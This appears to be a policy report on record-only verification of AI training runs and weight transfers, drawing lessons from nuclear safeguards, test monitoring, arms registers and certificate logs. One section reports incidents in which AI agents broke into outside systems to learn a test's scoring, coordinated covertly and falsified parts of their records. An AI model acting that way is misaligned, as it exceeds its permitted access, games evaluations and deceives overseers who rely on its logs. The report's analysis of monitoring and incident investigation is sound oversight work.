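When a check fails, the verifier knows that the log and the evidence disagree, but not why. Suppose it replays segment 4,217 of the example run, from day 43, and gets weights that differ from those Company A recorded. A chip may have made an error, the verifier's software may have mishandled an unusual case, or an engineer may have saved the wrong checkpoint. Or Company A may have trained the model on data it wanted to hide. Cankaya calls this the attribution problem. It is especially difficult in a record-only regime, where the verifier can't seize disks or make anyone testify.

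### Fault, error and deceit

Cankaya warns that checks deter less if operators know they can pass off any failure as a malfunction, but that false accusations will soon bring down the agreement if the verifier treats every bug as a violation. Cankaya cites the overconfident claims about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq as an example of escalating on ambiguous technical evidence.

Honest operators can easily outnumber cheats among those who fail a check. Suppose a verifier checks 100 operators, two of whom keep false logs, and 90% of false logs and 10% of honest ones fail. On average, 1.8 cheats and 9.8 honest operators fail, so an operator who fails has only about a 16% chance of being a cheat. A second failed check raises that chance to 62%, but only if the two checks are independent.

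Aumann and Lindell's *Security Against Covert Adversaries* requires a protocol to be "detection accurate", meaning that it has a negligible chance of accusing an honest party. Otherwise, a party caught cheating could blame an anomaly. A mathematical protocol can meet this standard, but a power meter can't, and neither can a replay of the training run that tolerates rounding differences.

For AI logs, people therefore have to determine what caused a mismatch. Cankaya wants engineers to test the system before use and learn which false alarms are typical. The two sides would also agree in advance on increasing levels of disclosure and investigation that reliably end in a finding of either error or malice. Cankaya doesn't specify those levels in the draft, and asks specialists in other kinds of weapons verification for ideas.

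### A ladder of six steps

A plausible procedure would start with the steps that harm an honest operator least:

1. **Repeat the measurement.** The verifier replays segment 4,217 on different machines. This exposes a random fault, but not a mistake that all the machines share.
2. **Ask for an explanation.** Company A might answer that a chip failed on day 43 and that it restarted from an earlier checkpoint. A repair record would support this, especially if its hash was in the log before the verifier asked.
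3. **Replay more samples.** The verifier takes the neighboring segments and 300 new ones at random. If 1% of the log were false, the random sample would have a 95% chance of including another false segment. If all 300 match, widespread falsehood is unlikely, but Company A could still have falsified segment 4,217 alone.
4. **Request a visit.** Inspectors could examine the machines and interview the engineers who were on duty. In the agreement that War on the Rocks imagines, a joint secretariat would request "managed access", a visit with agreed limits, when evidence suggested a violation.
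5. **Publish the finding.** The verifier states what it measured, what the operator answered and what remains unexplained.
6. **Refer it to someone with power.** This could be a regulator, a prosecutor or another government, and some treaty bodies already work this way.

Each step needs a deadline. If the operator had 30 days to respond to each of the first four steps, it could delay publication by 120 days, which is longer than the example run. The two sides also need to decide beforehand what counts as a serious breach and what should follow, as they would under the agreement proposed in War on the Rocks. If they wait until after a mismatch, they will probably argue about the definition instead of the evidence.

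The ladder may still end without an answer. Somebody then has to decide how much doubt to accept, which War on the Rocks describes as a political judgment. For example, in their failed 1963 talks on a complete nuclear test ban, the two governments proposed three and seven inspections a year, figures that no seismologist had worked out.

### What a refusal proves

In a record-only regime, the operator can refuse any request. A refusal is strong evidence only if honest operators rarely refuse the same thing. Suppose the verifier thinks there is a 5% chance that Company A has cheated, and that 90% of cheats would refuse. If only 1% of honest operators would refuse to produce files they had committed to, a refusal raises the probability of cheating to 83%. If 30% of honest operators would refuse a visit, because inspectors might see trade secrets, a refusal raises it only to 14%. (All these numbers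 are invented.)

| Step | Innocent reason for refusing | What a refusal shows |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the measurement | Each session in the secure room risks a leak | Little the first time, more if the operator blocks every repeat |
| Explanation | The engineers don't know, or lawyers advise silence | The mismatch remains unexplained |
| More samples | The operator has lost the files | Strong evidence of a breach if it had promised to keep them, but not of what it did |
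| Visit | Commercial or military secrets | Weak evidence by itself |
| Publication | The operator declines to comment on legal advice | Almost nothing |
| Referral | The authority lacks jurisdiction, staff or interest | Nothing about the operator, guilty or innocent |

Aumann and Lindell faced a similar question about a party that stops halfway through a computation. Their basic definition allows the other parties to treat stopping as cheating. They argue that an honest party whose computer crashes could save its work to disk and resume later. A crash that also destroyed the disk at the critical moment would be highly suspicious. The same reasoning suggests that operators should keep backups of the files behind every hash, so that a claim of accidental loss becomes hard to believe.

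A cheating party may also wait to see which question the verifier asks, and refuse only if it can't answer. Asharov and Orlandi prevent this in *Calling out Cheaters* by making each party commit to its answers to every possible question before it learns which question the other side has chosen. For the example run, Company A would have to bring all 10 petabytes of checkpoints into the secure room before the verifier drew its sample. A simpler solution is to count a missing file as a failed check, as Cankaya's design does.

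Asharov and Orlandi also explain why publishing a finding may achieve little. In Aumann and Lindell's model, a party that catches a cheat can't prove the cheating to others, because it could have made up the evidence, so the cheat loses its reputation only with the party that caught it. Asharov and Orlandi's protocol therefore produces a certificate of cheating that anyone can check. Nobody can forge one against an honest party, and it doesn't reveal the accuser's secrets.

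Two conflicting roots signed by Company A would come close to such a certificate. A failed replay wouldn't, because outsiders would need the secret weights to repeat it. The best substitute may be a joint statement signed by the operator, the verifier and the third party whose computers ran the replay, but an operator that expected to lose would have little reason to sign.

### When cheating pays

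Aumann and Lindell's model concerns a covert adversary, a party that is willing to cheat but doesn't want to be caught, such as a company or institution that would be damaged by the embarrassment. Their protocols guarantee that the honest parties will detect an attempt to cheat with at least a certain probability, called the deterrence factor, but don't prevent cheating. In the basic version, one party prepares two scrambled copies of a computation and the other opens one at random, so tampering with one copy carries a 50% chance of getting caught. Using ten copies raises this to 90%.

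A record-only verifier can't impose a penalty, so the rule from Cankaya's draft, which weighs the chance of detection and the penalty against the gain, needs another factor: the chance that somebody else acts. Cheating doesn't pay if:

chance of detection × chance that others act × penalty > gain

In an invented case, the gain from cheating is 3, the penalty is 10 and the chance of detection is 90%. If others act on 30% of detected violations, the expected penalty is 0.9 × 0.3 × 10 = 2.7, so cheating is worthwhile. At 60%, the expected penalty is 5.4, so cheating isn't worthwhile. The table gives the expected penalty for other combinations, to compare with the gain of 3.

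| Chance that others act | 50% detection | 90% detection | 100% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.5 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 60% | 3.0 | 5.4 | 6.0 |
| 90% | 4.5 | 8.1 | 9.0 |

If others act only 30% of the time, even perfect detection only makes a cheater's expected loss equal to the gain. If they act 60% of the time, the verifier could miss almost half of all cheating and still deter it. A verifier with good instruments but no allies would therefore do better to spend any additional money on finding allies.

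Asharov and Orlandi's formula requires a lower detection rate because it assumes that a cheat who gets caught doesn't receive the gain. If a penalty of 10 were certain to follow detection, any detection rate above 3/13, or 23%, would be enough to deter cheating. But a company caught hiding a training run still has the model, so the rule above counts the gain in full. Under that rule, the detection rate would have to exceed 30% even if the penalty were certain.

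False accusations also weaken deterrence, because they reduce the benefit of being honest. Suppose others act 60% of the time, but the verifier also wrongly accuses half of all honest operators. An honest operator's expected loss is then 0.5 × 0.6 × 10 = 3.0. Cheating raises that loss by only 2.4, which is less than the gain of 3, so operators again do better by cheating. This is partly why the early steps of the ladder are worth the delay.

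Nobody knows the real chance that others would act, and it probably varies widely. A government may punish a foreign company more readily than one of its own. The operator's estimate of that chance also matters more than the true figure. The model doesn't cover a state willing to break an agreement openly.

### Two incidents from 2026

Two incidents involving OpenAI offer some evidence on how long detection takes and how useful logs are afterwards. In both, the logs recorded AI agents' actions, not training runs or weight transfers. Dates for the Hugging Face incident are in UTC, and dates for the incident involving the Medicare portal, a website for Australian health statistics, are in Australian time.

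| Event | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access | 11–13 July | 19 June |
| OpenAI identifies it | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI tells the other party | 20 July | 10 September |
| The public learns of OpenAI's role | 21 July | 24 September |
| Days from first access to notice | 9 | 83 |

OpenAI had earlier warnings of the Hugging Face attack. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June about unusual activity in its research systems. Staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test but advised that the test could continue. After a second alert on 5 July, they took a compromised service offline, and testing resumed on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that some early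 signals could have led to a faster response. It now plans to define which signals require escalation and who can stop a test, an internal version of the ladder.

OpenAI and Hugging Face linked an intrusion at Hugging Face to OpenAI's agents by comparing records. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. On 19 July, another alert led OpenAI to investigate its agents, but at first it saw no link to the intrusion. The next day, its staff found Hugging Face login credentials among the files the agents had left behind. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation, and that the name of an OpenAI server appeared in its evidence. Together, the companies' records worked much like a two-sided record of a weight transfer, although nobody had planned this.

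OpenAI also had to find every copy of the model responsible. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving that family of models and locked the weights. On 29 July, they shut down another checkpoint from the same family, which they had since identified. A complete log of checkpoints and their locations might have let them do so six days earlier.

OpenAI invited outside investigators, whose work shows how much can be established without the power to compel answers. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged without permission. From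 these they established that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated and about 700 had joined the attack.

In July, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test, but METR later found from the transcripts that they did so mainly to learn how the test's scoring system worked.

In roughly 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, agents had falsified parts of the record, though only on a small scale. Some activity was missing from the data, and there was so much data that the investigators relied heavily on AI tools they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from the report. METR says OpenAI was forthcoming and removed nothing important without a note in the text. METR stands by its conclusions, but admits that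 the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its decisions about wording and redactions. Investigators would have less reason to worry about this if they could demand access.

The Medicare incident took much longer to come to light. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, based on documents released in parliament, reports that OpenAI found it while reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. OpenAI recorded the incident by 12 August but waited another 29 days before emailing Services Australia, the agency responsible. The email went to an address for tips from the public, and staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the security flaw on 15 September.

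OpenAI used the logs to list what its agent had read and to report that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records. The agency then searched its own logs to check that the agent had done nothing else. It had not opened an investigation on the basis of those logs in the previous 12 weeks. At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

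Kwon said OpenAI delayed because it wanted to understand the facts first. He now thinks it is better to report partial information. A verifier working through the steps faces the same choice, and could reduce the harm by telling the affected party at step 1 and the public only at step 5.

Searching old logs is also expensive. Information Age reports that OpenAI was using about 7,000 chips to review 50 petabytes of data, at more than $500,000 a day. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that the review goes back to November 2025. Monitoring agents as they work seems much faster. Kwon told the hearing that such monitoring had allowed OpenAI to alert New South Wales to a later incident within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

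In response to the Medicare disclosure, the Australian government set up a taskforce, ordered a rapid review and began considering mandatory reporting of such incidents. None of these is a penalty, and all depended on OpenAI's decision to send the email.

An unlogged training run might stay secret for longer, because it has no victim with records to compare. With the Medicare delay of 83 days, the example cluster would have done 7.2 × 10^26 FLOP, or 83% of its run, before anyone outside the company heard. With a delay of 48 hours, it would have done 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. That is already above the EU's reporting threshold, but someone would still have 98 days to respond before the run ended. A weight transfer would have finished long before either notice arrived.

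## What happened in other fields where monitors could record but not stop?

Monitors in other fields have worked for decades without the power to stop what they record. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which has some of the longest experience, checks whether states use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. If its inspectors find that a state has broken its agreement, the agency can report the state to the United Nations (UN) Security Council, but it can't seize the material.

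### Accounting for plutonium

Each nuclear facility keeps a ledger of its material. Periodically, the operator takes inventory, inspectors verify the count, and the two sides look for an explanation if the ledger and the count differ. Seals and cameras monitor the material between visits. According to a 2022 IAEA glossary, inspectors don't need to recheck the fuel in a reactor core that has stayed under seal since their last full verification. A hash can't replace a seal in this way because copying a model doesn't change its hash.

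The agency also keeps records of transfers from both the sender and the receiver. Its staff match each shipment with a receipt at another facility, at home or abroad, and twice a year they send states the results and ask about any unresolved transfers. They also compare amounts. If the shipper reports 100 kilograms in a drum and the receiver measures 95, the records show a difference of 5 kilograms.

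Inspectors plan their work around a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make a nuclear bomb. For plutonium this is 8 kilograms. The 2001 edition of the IAEA glossary also sets goals for how quickly inspectors should detect a diversion: one month for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that has not been in a reactor, three months for the same materials in used fuel, and a year for material that needs further enrichment or time in a reactor.

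The agency based these periods on how long a state would need to turn the material into bomb components. That takes one to three weeks for pure plutonium compounds and one to three months for plutonium in used fuel. Plutonium metal takes only seven to ten days, so inspectors who met their one-month goal might still be too late.

Measurement errors limit what the accounts can reveal. The 2022 glossary expects a plant that separates plutonium from used fuel to balance its books with a standard error of 1%. Suppose such a plant handles 800 kilograms between two stocktakings, which makes the standard error 8 kilograms. The older edition usually limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the inspectors should then raise an alarm only when the apparent loss exceeds:

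1.645 × 8 kilograms = 13.2 kilograms

If someone had taken 8 kilograms, the measured loss would exceed this limit only 26% of the time. The older glossary calls a 90% chance of detection "high" and a 20% chance "low". A 90% chance of detecting an 8-kilogram loss would require the plant to handle no more than about 273 kilograms between stocktakings.

By the same calculation, the verifier would need a standard error of about 0.4% to have a 90% chance of detecting an unrecorded run of 10^25 FLOP on the example cluster, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The 2022 glossary gives expected errors of 0.2% to 0.3% for plants that enrich uranium or make uranium fuel. Such accuracy is therefore possible in a mature industry, but nuclear operators have had decades to improve their instruments.

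### North Korea's false declaration

In 1992, North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated plutonium only once, producing about 90 grams, or about 1% of a significant quantity. Chemical traces in the inspectors' samples showed that it had separated plutonium at least three times, and American satellite images showed two undeclared sites that probably held nuclear waste. The agency now knew that the declaration was false, but could not tell how much plutonium it left out.

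In February 1993 the International Atomic Energy Agency asked to inspect two sites in North Korea. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April the agency's board reported the case to the UN Security Council. On 11 May the Council adopted Resolution 825, which called on North Korea to reconsider and to honor its safeguards agreement but imposed no sanctions.

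The United States then negotiated a deal, and in 1994 North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and the promise of two new reactors. Inspectors monitored the freeze for eight years. When the deal collapsed in December 2002, North Korea broke the seals, disabled the cameras and expelled the inspectors. Other governments knew almost immediately, but North Korea still tested a bomb in October 2006.

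The inspectors had checked the accuracy of the declaration well. Their finding led to a useful freeze because the United States had something to offer, and the freeze lasted only as long as both governments wanted it. North Korea's refusal was also informative. The 2001 glossary lists denial of access among possible "anomalies", alongside missing seals and tampering with equipment, so an inspectorate can report a refusal without first proving what the state was hiding.

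It was harder to verify that states had declared everything. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had run a secret weapons program while the IAEA was routinely checking its declared material. In 1993 the agency began a reform intended to show whether states' declarations were complete as well as correct. The reform led in 1997 to a model for additional agreements, under which states give inspectors more information and wider access.

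The strictest nuclear checks still don't apply to the states that would matter most in an AI agreement. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency's conclusions about the five recognized nuclear powers, which include the United States and China, covered material in selected facilities. For a state without nuclear weapons that has accepted the additional agreement, the agency can reach a conclusion about all nuclear material in the country.

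### Recording nuclear tests

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs a worldwide network of sensors that record vibrations in the ground, sound waves in the oceans and the air, and radioactive particles and gases. The treaty bans all nuclear explosions but has never entered into force, because several states whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. According to *About the Treaty*, a page from NORSAR, a Norwegian institute that contributes to the network, 337 facilities are planned and about 90% of the system is in place. The network's best-known results are its detections of all six North Korean nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017.

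The CTBTO's monitoring network was only partly built when North Korea carried out its first nuclear test. More than 20 seismic stations still recorded the test (Scoop, *CTBTO Vs. System To Monitor Nuclear Test Ban*), and a station in Yellowknife, Canada, 7,500 kilometers away, detected a radioactive gas consistent with a leak from it. More than 100 stations contributed to the analysis of the sixth test, on 3 September 2017. The organization prepared to brief its member states that day, according to a statement by its head (CTBTO, 2017).

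North Korea's September 2017 nuclear test took place at 03:30 UTC. Many stations in different countries recorded it, which provides strong corroboration because no government could have altered the readings of all the others before analysts compared them. CTBTO's *September 2017 DPRK Nuclear Test* explains that analysts still had to revise their first magnitude estimate from 5.8 to 6.1, which on a logarithmic scale means waves about twice as large.

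Vibrations can reveal an explosion but not whether it was nuclear. To confirm that it was, the organization needs to detect radioactive material, usually xenon gas, which wind has to carry to a sensor. After the 2013 test, it took almost two months for stations in Japan and Russia (CTBTO names Takasaki and Ussuriysk) to detect xenon that confirmed a nuclear reaction. Defense One's *North Korea Is Testing Not Just Bombs* (2017) says that monitors have usually found such traces after North Korean tests, but that much depends on whether the underground cavity leaks or collapses.

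The treaty provides for inspections that could settle a doubtful case, but states can request them only once it is in force. Doubt about the xenon mattered little because North Korea announced its tests. A small test that a state wanted to keep secret would be harder to confirm. The network also has gaps, and Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2018* (2018) noted slow progress on stations in China, Egypt and Iran.

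The Security Council acted on the tests much faster than it had on the false declaration. It imposed sanctions five days after the first test and tightened them eight days after the sixth. The monitoring network of a treaty that isn't legally in force thus produced evidence that governments accepted and used. With that evidence, governments didn't have to argue about whether North Korea had tested, only about how to respond. But the sanctions after the first test didn't prevent the next five.

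### Arms transfers reported by both sides

The UN Register of Conventional Arms is the closest existing equivalent to a log of weight transfers. Every year since 1993, the UN has asked all member states to report the previous year's exports and imports of seven kinds of weapon, including tanks, combat aircraft, warships and missiles. Reporting is voluntary. The UN's disarmament office publishes the reports but has no inspectors, so anyone checking an entry has to compare the exporter's figures with the importer's or look for other evidence.

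Participation in the UN Register of Conventional Arms peaked at 124 states in 2001. Wezeman (2019), in *Reporting to the United Nations Register of Conventional Arms for 2017*, counted only 48 reports for 2017, a quarter of the UN's members. By the summer of 2022, just 37 states had reported for 2021, according to Holtom, Mensah and Nicolin (2022), in *The Case for Strengthening Transparency in Conventional Arms Transfers*. Slides from the secretariat of the Arms Trade Treaty, a separate agreement, seem to show a partial recovery, with about 76 reports for 2024. One likely reason is that states can now ask the secretariat to forward their treaty report to the Register instead of preparing two.

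Much of the earlier fall came from states that had nothing to report. Such states filed 59% of all reports in 2000–2003, but only 10% of those for 2020. If these percentages held in 2001 and 2021, the number of reports listing transfers fell from about 51 to 33, a much smaller drop than in the total. The empty reports were still valuable, because without them nobody can tell whether a state bought no weapons or didn't reply. Operators should therefore have to make an entry in an AI log even for months when they transfer no weights.

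The large exporters have mostly kept reporting. Nine of the ten largest exporters filed reports for 2017, compared with three of the ten largest importers. The UN can therefore plausibly estimate that the Register captures over 90% of the world's arms trade, even though most states don't take part. But because fewer large importers report, exporters' entries often have no importer's entry to match. Wezeman's count for 2017 found that few entries were confirmed by the other side.

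| Result of comparison, 2017 | Exporters' entries | Importers' entries |
|---|---|---|
| Match | 20 | 20 |
| Other state reported, but no entry matches | 61 | 33 |
| Other state filed no report | 141 | 7 |
| Outside the Register's definitions, or a mistake in the number of units | 78 | 23 |
| No receiver named | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 306 | 83 |

Where both states had reported, only 20 of the exporters' 81 entries (25%) and 20 of the importers' 53 entries (38%) matched, even though Wezeman accepted figures that differed by up to 25%. SIPRI (2015), the Stockholm peace research institute where Wezeman works, had earlier found a similar lack of agreement for 2014. In 50 cases, both the exporter and the importer had filed a report. The numbers agreed exactly in 5 of these and differed in 6, and in the other 39 one side had left the transfer out.

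With so few matches, the capture-recapture method described earlier for weight transfers gives an estimated total of 81 × 53 / 20, or about 215 transfers. The two sides together listed only 114, so about 100 would be missing from both sets of reports. This estimate is almost certainly unreliable, because many of the unmatched entries probably describe the same delivery in different ways, and the method counts each of them as a separate transfer.

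States disagree about dates, categories and what counts as a transfer. The United States doesn't report weapons it has leased or lent, because it still owns them, but the states that receive them often do. The United Kingdom reported 8 Typhoon aircraft for Saudi Arabia in 2014 while the manufacturer reported 11, because the British government had given a yearly average based on export licenses instead of counting deliveries. An AI log could easily have the same problem if Company A licensed the example model to a cloud provider and only one of them considered this a transfer. A clear definition would prevent many such mismatches, and matching hashes would avoid arguments about whether two entries concerned the same file.

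Some omissions are harder to excuse. In 2017, officials announced that Russia had delivered at least four T-72B3 tanks to Belarus, which used them in an exercise a few months later. Neither country included the transfer in its report, so comparing the two reports could not by itself have revealed it. Wezeman suggests that such gaps may be mistakes, or that the two sides may have agreed to leave a transfer out.

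The Acronym Institute, a disarmament group, noted that Hungary reported importing 100 tanks from Belarus in 1996, while Belarus reported no exports to Hungary. It found the general level of mismatches unacceptable but said that some are probably healthy, because states whose figures always match may have agreed on them beforehand.

Secrecy is also harder to keep when both sides record a transfer, because either side can disclose what the other withholds. Australia listed the number of missiles and launchers it had bought from the United States as "Not declared", but the United States reported four. Similarly, if Company A sent a model to Company B and hid the receiver's name behind a salted hash, anyone could still identify the receiver from an entry that Company B published in plain text.

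The Register's most useful result came partly by accident. Ukraine's report for 2007 listed tanks, artillery and small arms delivered to Kenya. In 2008, pirates seized a ship carrying more weapons on the same route. Journalists and arms specialists then established that at least some of the weapons sent to Kenya had gone on to South Sudan. Holtom and colleagues write that Ukraine's entry helped both confidential talks between governments and a public debate in Kenya. The entry was accurate, but it recorded only the first recipient. A log of weight transfers would have the same weakness if Company B passed the model on without recording the transfer.

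Making the reports compulsory helps somewhat. By March 2019, 61% of the states required to report for 2017 under the Arms Trade Treaty had done so, compared with 25% for the voluntary Register. The other 39% were more than nine months late. States have also become less willing to publish what they file. For 2021, 20 of the 64 annual reports under the treaty were closed to the public, up from two of the first 54.

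### Website certificates in public logs

Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs from which the Merkle-tree method comes, has had more success with a record that blocks nothing. When a browser opens a secure website, it checks a certificate in which a company called a certificate authority vouches for the site's identity. But almost any authority the browser trusts can issue a certificate for almost any site, and the site's owner may never find out.

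In July 2011, an attacker broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued more than 500 false certificates. One of them covered Google's websites, and somebody used it to intercept the traffic of around 300,000 internet addresses, mostly in Iran. DigiNotar noticed the intrusion that month and revoked the false certificates it found, but it didn't warn the browser makers. The public learned of the attack only in late August, after an Iranian user reported a warning from Google's Chrome browser, which had a built-in list of the authorities allowed to issue certificates for Google's sites.

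Within days, the main browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar's certificates. The company was bankrupt by the end of September. Investigators never compiled a complete list of the false certificates because DigiNotar had kept many of its records on machines the attacker controlled.

Engineers at Google designed logs that certificate authorities couldn't rewrite without detection. An authority sends each new certificate to several public logs, which return a signed promise to include it within a fixed time, usually a day. The logs record certificates without checking whether they're legitimate. Site owners and independent researchers search the logs for certificates that shouldn't have been issued, and browser makers decide what to do about an authority that issued one.

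Certificate logs worked well for detection in the case of Symantec, then one of the largest certificate authorities. On 14 September 2015, one of its brands issued a test certificate for google.com without Google's permission. Google found it in the logs and announced this four days later. Symantec first said it had issued 23 unauthorized test certificates. Google soon found more in the logs, and Symantec then searched further and found another 164 for existing sites and 2,458 for domains nobody had registered.

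In January 2017, an independent researcher found more improper Symantec certificates in the logs. Google's engineers then argued that weak supervision of Symantec's partners cast doubt on at least 30,000 certificates, while Symantec maintained that only 127 were faulty. The logs showed which certificates existed, but not how carefully anyone had checked each applicant, so this part of the dispute depended on audits and Symantec's own answers.

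Google withdrew trust from Symantec's certificates in stages. Symantec sold the business in 2017, and Chrome rejected the last of the old certificates in October 2018, three years after the first discovery. Symantec had issued a large share of the certificates in use, so rejecting them all at once would have cut off many honest websites. DigiNotar was small enough for browser makers to drop within days.

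Certificate Transparency owes much of its completeness to enforcement by web browsers. Since 2018, Chrome has refused new certificates without proof of submission to a log, and Apple's Safari does the same. An authority can still issue an unlogged certificate, but most visitors' browsers will reject it. The logs still accept all certificates, including false ones, which allows researchers to find the false ones.

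### Where the comparisons break down

The cases differ widely in how long outsiders took to learn of an event and how long anyone then took to act.

| Event | Until outsiders knew | From then until action | Who acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea's undeclared plutonium, 1989–91 | About one to three years | Less than a year to a Security Council resolution | Security Council, then the United States |
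| North Korea's sixth nuclear test | Same day | 8 days | Security Council |
| Arms transfer reported on time to the Register | 5 to 17 months | Often no action | Governments, if anyone |
| DigiNotar's false certificate for Google | About seven weeks | Days | Browser makers |
| Symantec's first known test certificate for Google | 4 days | Three years to complete removal | Browser makers |

The Register's records are delayed because states have until 31 May to report all of the previous year's transfers. On the same schedule, Company A would have until 31 May 2028, almost a year, to report the example transfer of 12 June 2027.

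Nuclear inspectors can aim to detect a theft within weeks or months because stolen material usually needs a good deal of work before it becomes a weapon. A copied model is ready to use as soon as the receiver loads it onto suitable chips, so no realistic inspection schedule could give a similar warning. Stocktaking wouldn't reveal the copying either, because the original stays in place.

The nuclear comparison is more useful for training runs, because a chip-hour, like a quantity of plutonium, can't be used twice. Nuclear test monitoring is a poorer guide. Seismic instruments in other countries can detect an underground explosion whether or not the government cooperates, but the computing inside a data center produces no comparable signal at a distance. Harack and colleagues think methods that work without a state's cooperation are of limited use for learning what its computers are doing,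 and they put more hope in checks that the state helps carry out.

The Register can be checked against outside reports, an advantage that a log of weight transfers would lack. Tanks and aircraft are large, and manufacturers, officials and journalists often report their delivery. Wezeman could therefore tell that the four tanks for Belarus were missing from the Register.

An even more important difference from certificates is that weights can be used without being shown to anyone. A false certificate is useful only if the attacker shows it to somebody's browser, and the browser can reject it if it lacks proof of logging. The logs therefore receive nearly every certificate that would work in a major browser. But Company B could run an unlogged copy of the example model on its own chips for years without having to produce a log entry.

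## How does recording compare with a power to stop transfers?

A gated regime for AI needs a point that every transfer or training run has to pass and that somebody can close. Browsers provide such a point for website certificates. Some proposed gates for AI would keep the weights from leaving a building, while others would keep the receiver's chips from running them.

### Where a gate can stand

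The simplest gate is a rule that two people must approve every transfer. Company A encrypts the example model and splits the key between two officers, so neither can send out a usable copy alone. If each officer would approve 5% of illicit transfers, out of carelessness or for a bribe, and they decide independently, both would approve only 0.25%. But either officer can also refuse a lawful transfer. If each wrongly refuses 3% of them, the pair blocks 1 − 0.97^2, or 5.9%, of lawful transfers.

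Two officers of one company aren't independent if the company itself wants to transfer its weights, so a regulator can't rely on requiring both signatures to prevent the transfer. Approval by two parties deals with this by giving half of the key to an outsider, such as an auditor or a government.

An automatic block on outgoing data needs no signature for ordinary traffic. A device on the outgoing cable lets through whatever matches an approved transfer or a customer's request and stops the rest. The device has to hold data until it has checked it. On a 100-gigabit-per-second link, letting traffic through during a one-minute check would release 750 gigabytes, three times the size of the compressed copy of the example model.

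Other gates act on the chips. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists controls for data centers that include kill switches on chips and limits on the links between chips. A chip could also require a signed license to run, and stop when the license expires unless an authority renews it. If the authority decided to stop the example run just after issuing a 30-day license, the cluster could do another 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP before it stopped. With one-day licenses, it could do at most 8.64 × 10^24. However, if the licensing office's computers then failed for a day, all 100,000 chips would stand idle, which would cost $4.8 million at $2 per chip-hour.

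An expiring license can't prevent Company A from copying the model to Company B, but it might prevent Company B from running the copy. It is the only one of these kinds of gates that can still help after a transfer, and it works only on chips that need the license.

Plan A, the scenario in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, would give both the United States and China the power to stop AI chips. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, by a blogger who contributed some of the plan's text, explains that chips in registered data centers would eventually carry cryptographic software that lets either government halt their work at any time. Until that software is ready, the data centers could have cruder kill switches. The countries could also build new data centers in third countries, where a rival could destroy them without attacking the owner's territory.

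Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, gave the reason in an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026). While a deal to slow AI lasted, the world would keep building chips. If the deal collapsed, both countries could race with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as before. Kokotajlo therefore wants any data center built under the deal to be destroyed if the deal fails. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* treats this extra computing power as a serious danger, particularly for people who think the present course is fairly safe. A failed deal could cause an explosive race that a shortage of chips would otherwise have prevented.

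Letting either government halt the chips makes a wrongful halt more likely. Suppose each government has an independent 5% chance per year of halting them by mistake or to put pressure on the other. The chance that at least one does so within ten years is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. If a halt required both governments, the chance would be about 2.5%. But then neither could stop the other from cheating, which would defeat the purpose of the arrangement.

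### The American license for weights

The United States briefly had a rule that would have required a license to export some model weights. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, covered the weights of the most advanced closed models, meaning models whose weights aren't published. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* gives the rule's threshold for the frontier as 10^26 FLOP, and the example model would have been well above that.

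Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* explains that the rule also required records. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau restricted exports worldwide and then offered exemptions, which, according to the paper, gave it leverage to make data center providers track their deployment of advanced chips and closed weights around the world and report on it regularly. A company would have had reason to keep good records, because it could lose its exemption without them.

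On 13 May 2025, the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule. Companies did not yet have to comply, so nobody found out whether it worked. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the department said the rule would have stifled innovation and burdened companies with new requirements.

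A much narrower condition on weights returned in January 2026, as part of new terms for selling certain chips to China. Astral Codex Ten reports that chipmakers must certify that their customers have promised not to disclose the weights of any model trained on the chips without informing the US government. The terms restrict chip sales, but disclosing weights requires only notice, not permission. If a customer broke the promise, the government could presumably refuse the next shipment of chips, but that wouldn't undo the disclosure.

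### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, the US government used export law for the first time to control access to an AI model. Anthropic had just released its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government sent a letter ordering the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. The company couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours.

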